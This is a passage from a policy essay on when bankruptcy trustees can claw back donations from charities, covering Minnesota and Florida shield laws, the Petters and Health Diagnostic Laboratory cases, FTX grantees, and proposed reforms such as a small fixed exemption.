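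For gifts less than two years old, Minnesota's law still lets creditors recover the money if the donor meant to cheat them or was insolvent. The insolvency rule does not apply to gifts within the same size limits as the 1998 federal exemption. Pender (2012), in *Clawbacks of fraudulent transfers to charities*, a summary for the state's House of Representatives, noted that the main drawback for victims is that they may not discover the fraud or the gift until the two years have passed. Ponzi schemes often last much longer than that. Pender also described a test of whether the charity had reasonable cause to suspect the donor, but the enacted text contains no test that general.

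The new law's protection had limits. Three foundations had received promissory notes (written promises by Petters's companies to repay a loan) from people who had lent the companies money, and had then collected the payments. They relied on the new law to ask a court to dismiss Kelley's claims. In *Order re* (2015), Judge Gregory Kishel of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota refused. He reasoned that Petters's companies had been paying a debt rather than making a contribution, and that the foundations might count as investors because they had allegedly renewed notes and, in one case, turned down a lower interest rate. A charity that accepts a loan, a share or a token and then manages it for profit could face a similar argument elsewhere.

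Florida followed in 2013, and its House passed the bill by 114 votes to none (Florida House of Representatives, *Final Bill Analysis*, 2013). According to a Florida Senate summary, a charity there has a defence if it received the gift in good faith more than two years before the lawsuit or bankruptcy.

Neither law would have done much for FTX's grantees. Nearly all the disputed gifts date from 2022, and a bankruptcy estate can use federal law to reclaim gifts made in the two years before bankruptcy, regardless of state law. The main exception is about $2.7 million that Effective Ventures' American charity received in 2018 and 2019. According to a commenter on a forum thread by Habryka, the estate gave up its claim to that money in return for full repayment of the 2022 gifts. A state shield could protect older gifts like these.

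### Churches at two removes from a bankrupt company

Federal law can let a bankruptcy trustee pursue charities that received a company's money indirectly, as a Virginia case shows. Health Diagnostic Laboratory, a blood-testing company, paid more than $220 million in commissions to a sales firm, BlueWave, and went bankrupt in 2015. Courts later ruled that the commissions were illegal and that the company had received nothing of legal value for them. By then BlueWave's two owners had given millions of dollars to churches and other charities. The company's trustee, Richard Arrowsmith, tried to recover the money from those recipients.

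St. Andrew's, a Methodist church in Alabama, had spent its share on things like Christmas presents for poor families and a helicopter that dropped plastic Easter eggs. It threw away the first letter about the bankruptcy. It settled for $468,000 and refinanced its building to pay, which doubled its debt to about $920,000, according to MinistryWatch's *Bankruptcy Case Forces Churches to Repay Hundreds of Thousands of Dollars*. Another Methodist church argued at trial in 2023 that the donor had received value in the satisfaction of doing good, but the judge ruled against it, holding that value must be a measurable economic benefit.

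The ruling weakens the position of any research group that gets its grants through an intermediary, because the group's promise to do the work may not count as value. Its position would be stronger if the intermediary received something it could have bought elsewhere, such as a commissioned report or a dataset.

Two more churches argued that the 1998 federal exemption for charitable donations protected them. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) rejected this because Congress had written the exemption into the section on undoing transfers, not the section on recovering money from later recipients. The judge accepted that the result could put a church "in a difficult position" but left the question of fairness to Congress. Kishel had likewise called the problem a "troubling conundrum" for any court. Neither judge asked for a change in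 the law. Kevin Funk, a lawyer for several of the churches, made the clearest call for one, asking Congress to protect recipients that never dealt with the bankrupt company.

In *A Trustee's Dilemma*, Arrowsmith and Falabella, who was Arrowsmith's lawyer, defend the lawsuits. They argue that a trustee has a duty to collect what he can for creditors and could hardly justify ignoring a large claim against a defendant with no real defence. On their reading, Congress passed the 1998 act mainly to protect people's freedom to give to their church, and to stop trustees in ordinary personal bankruptcies from relying on recovered church donations. A witness had told Congress that fraud cases would still hurt innocent churches, but that such cases would be rare.

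### Who should bear the loss

Kelley compared Petters's gifts to money that a bank robber drops in a collection plate on his way home, which nobody thinks the church should keep. Burton Wiand, a lawyer who has recovered money for victims of Ponzi schemes, added that fraudsters give to charity partly to attract new victims. In *Proposed legislation to shield charities from fraudulent conveyance claims provides unnecessary relief*, an article against Florida's bill, he argued that charities can usually survive the loss better than people who have lost their savings, and that a trustee who knows the facts, not a legislature, should decide.

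The charities' best argument for a shorter time limit is that a charity that spent a gift six years ago can repay it only with money that other people gave for something else. Nonprofit Quarterly, weighing the arguments over these laws, noted that a shorter limit also makes a charity's position more predictable. The strength of the creditors' claim varies too. Petters's victims included people who had lent him money, while the largest creditors in the Virginia case included the insurers Aetna and Cigna. The trustee and his advisers also took a share. In one quarter, he earned $45,000 and nine other firms earned $874,000.

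Leaving the decision to trustees, as Wiand prefers, works well when the trustee is someone like Kelley, who was lenient with charities that shared their financial records. St. Andrew's got a 10% discount for paying quickly. The strongest reason to change the law is that a charity's survival shouldn't depend so much on which trustee the court appoints.

Extending the federal exemption to companies unchanged would be a mistake. A limit of 15% of gross income suits a person, whose income roughly measures what they can afford. A supermarket chain with $10 billion of sales and $200 million of profit could give away $1.5 billion, more than seven times its profit, while its suppliers went unpaid. FTX had about $1 billion of revenue in 2021, so it could have given away about $150 million that year, nearly as much as all the awards the Future Fund had made by September 2022. A limit based on profit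 would be tighter, but a fraudulent company can report profits it never made.

A small fixed exemption looks much easier to defend. Congress could let any recipient who acted in good faith keep up to, say, $50,000 in total from one bankrupt donor. The law on preferences already has a similar minimum. The awards below $50,000 that the Future Fund had made by June 2022 totaled roughly 0.0125% of the value of FTX's bankruptcy plan. An exemption would have spared many of the recipients a demand letter and years of worry, at almost no cost to creditors.

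Larger grants need a different rule, and Congress could borrow the defence of change of position. A charity that spent the money in good faith would then repay only the amount by which the gift left it better off. Creditors would lose more under that rule, and charities would have some incentive to spend doubtful gifts quickly. Limiting the defence to money spent before the donor's troubles became public would remove most of that incentive.
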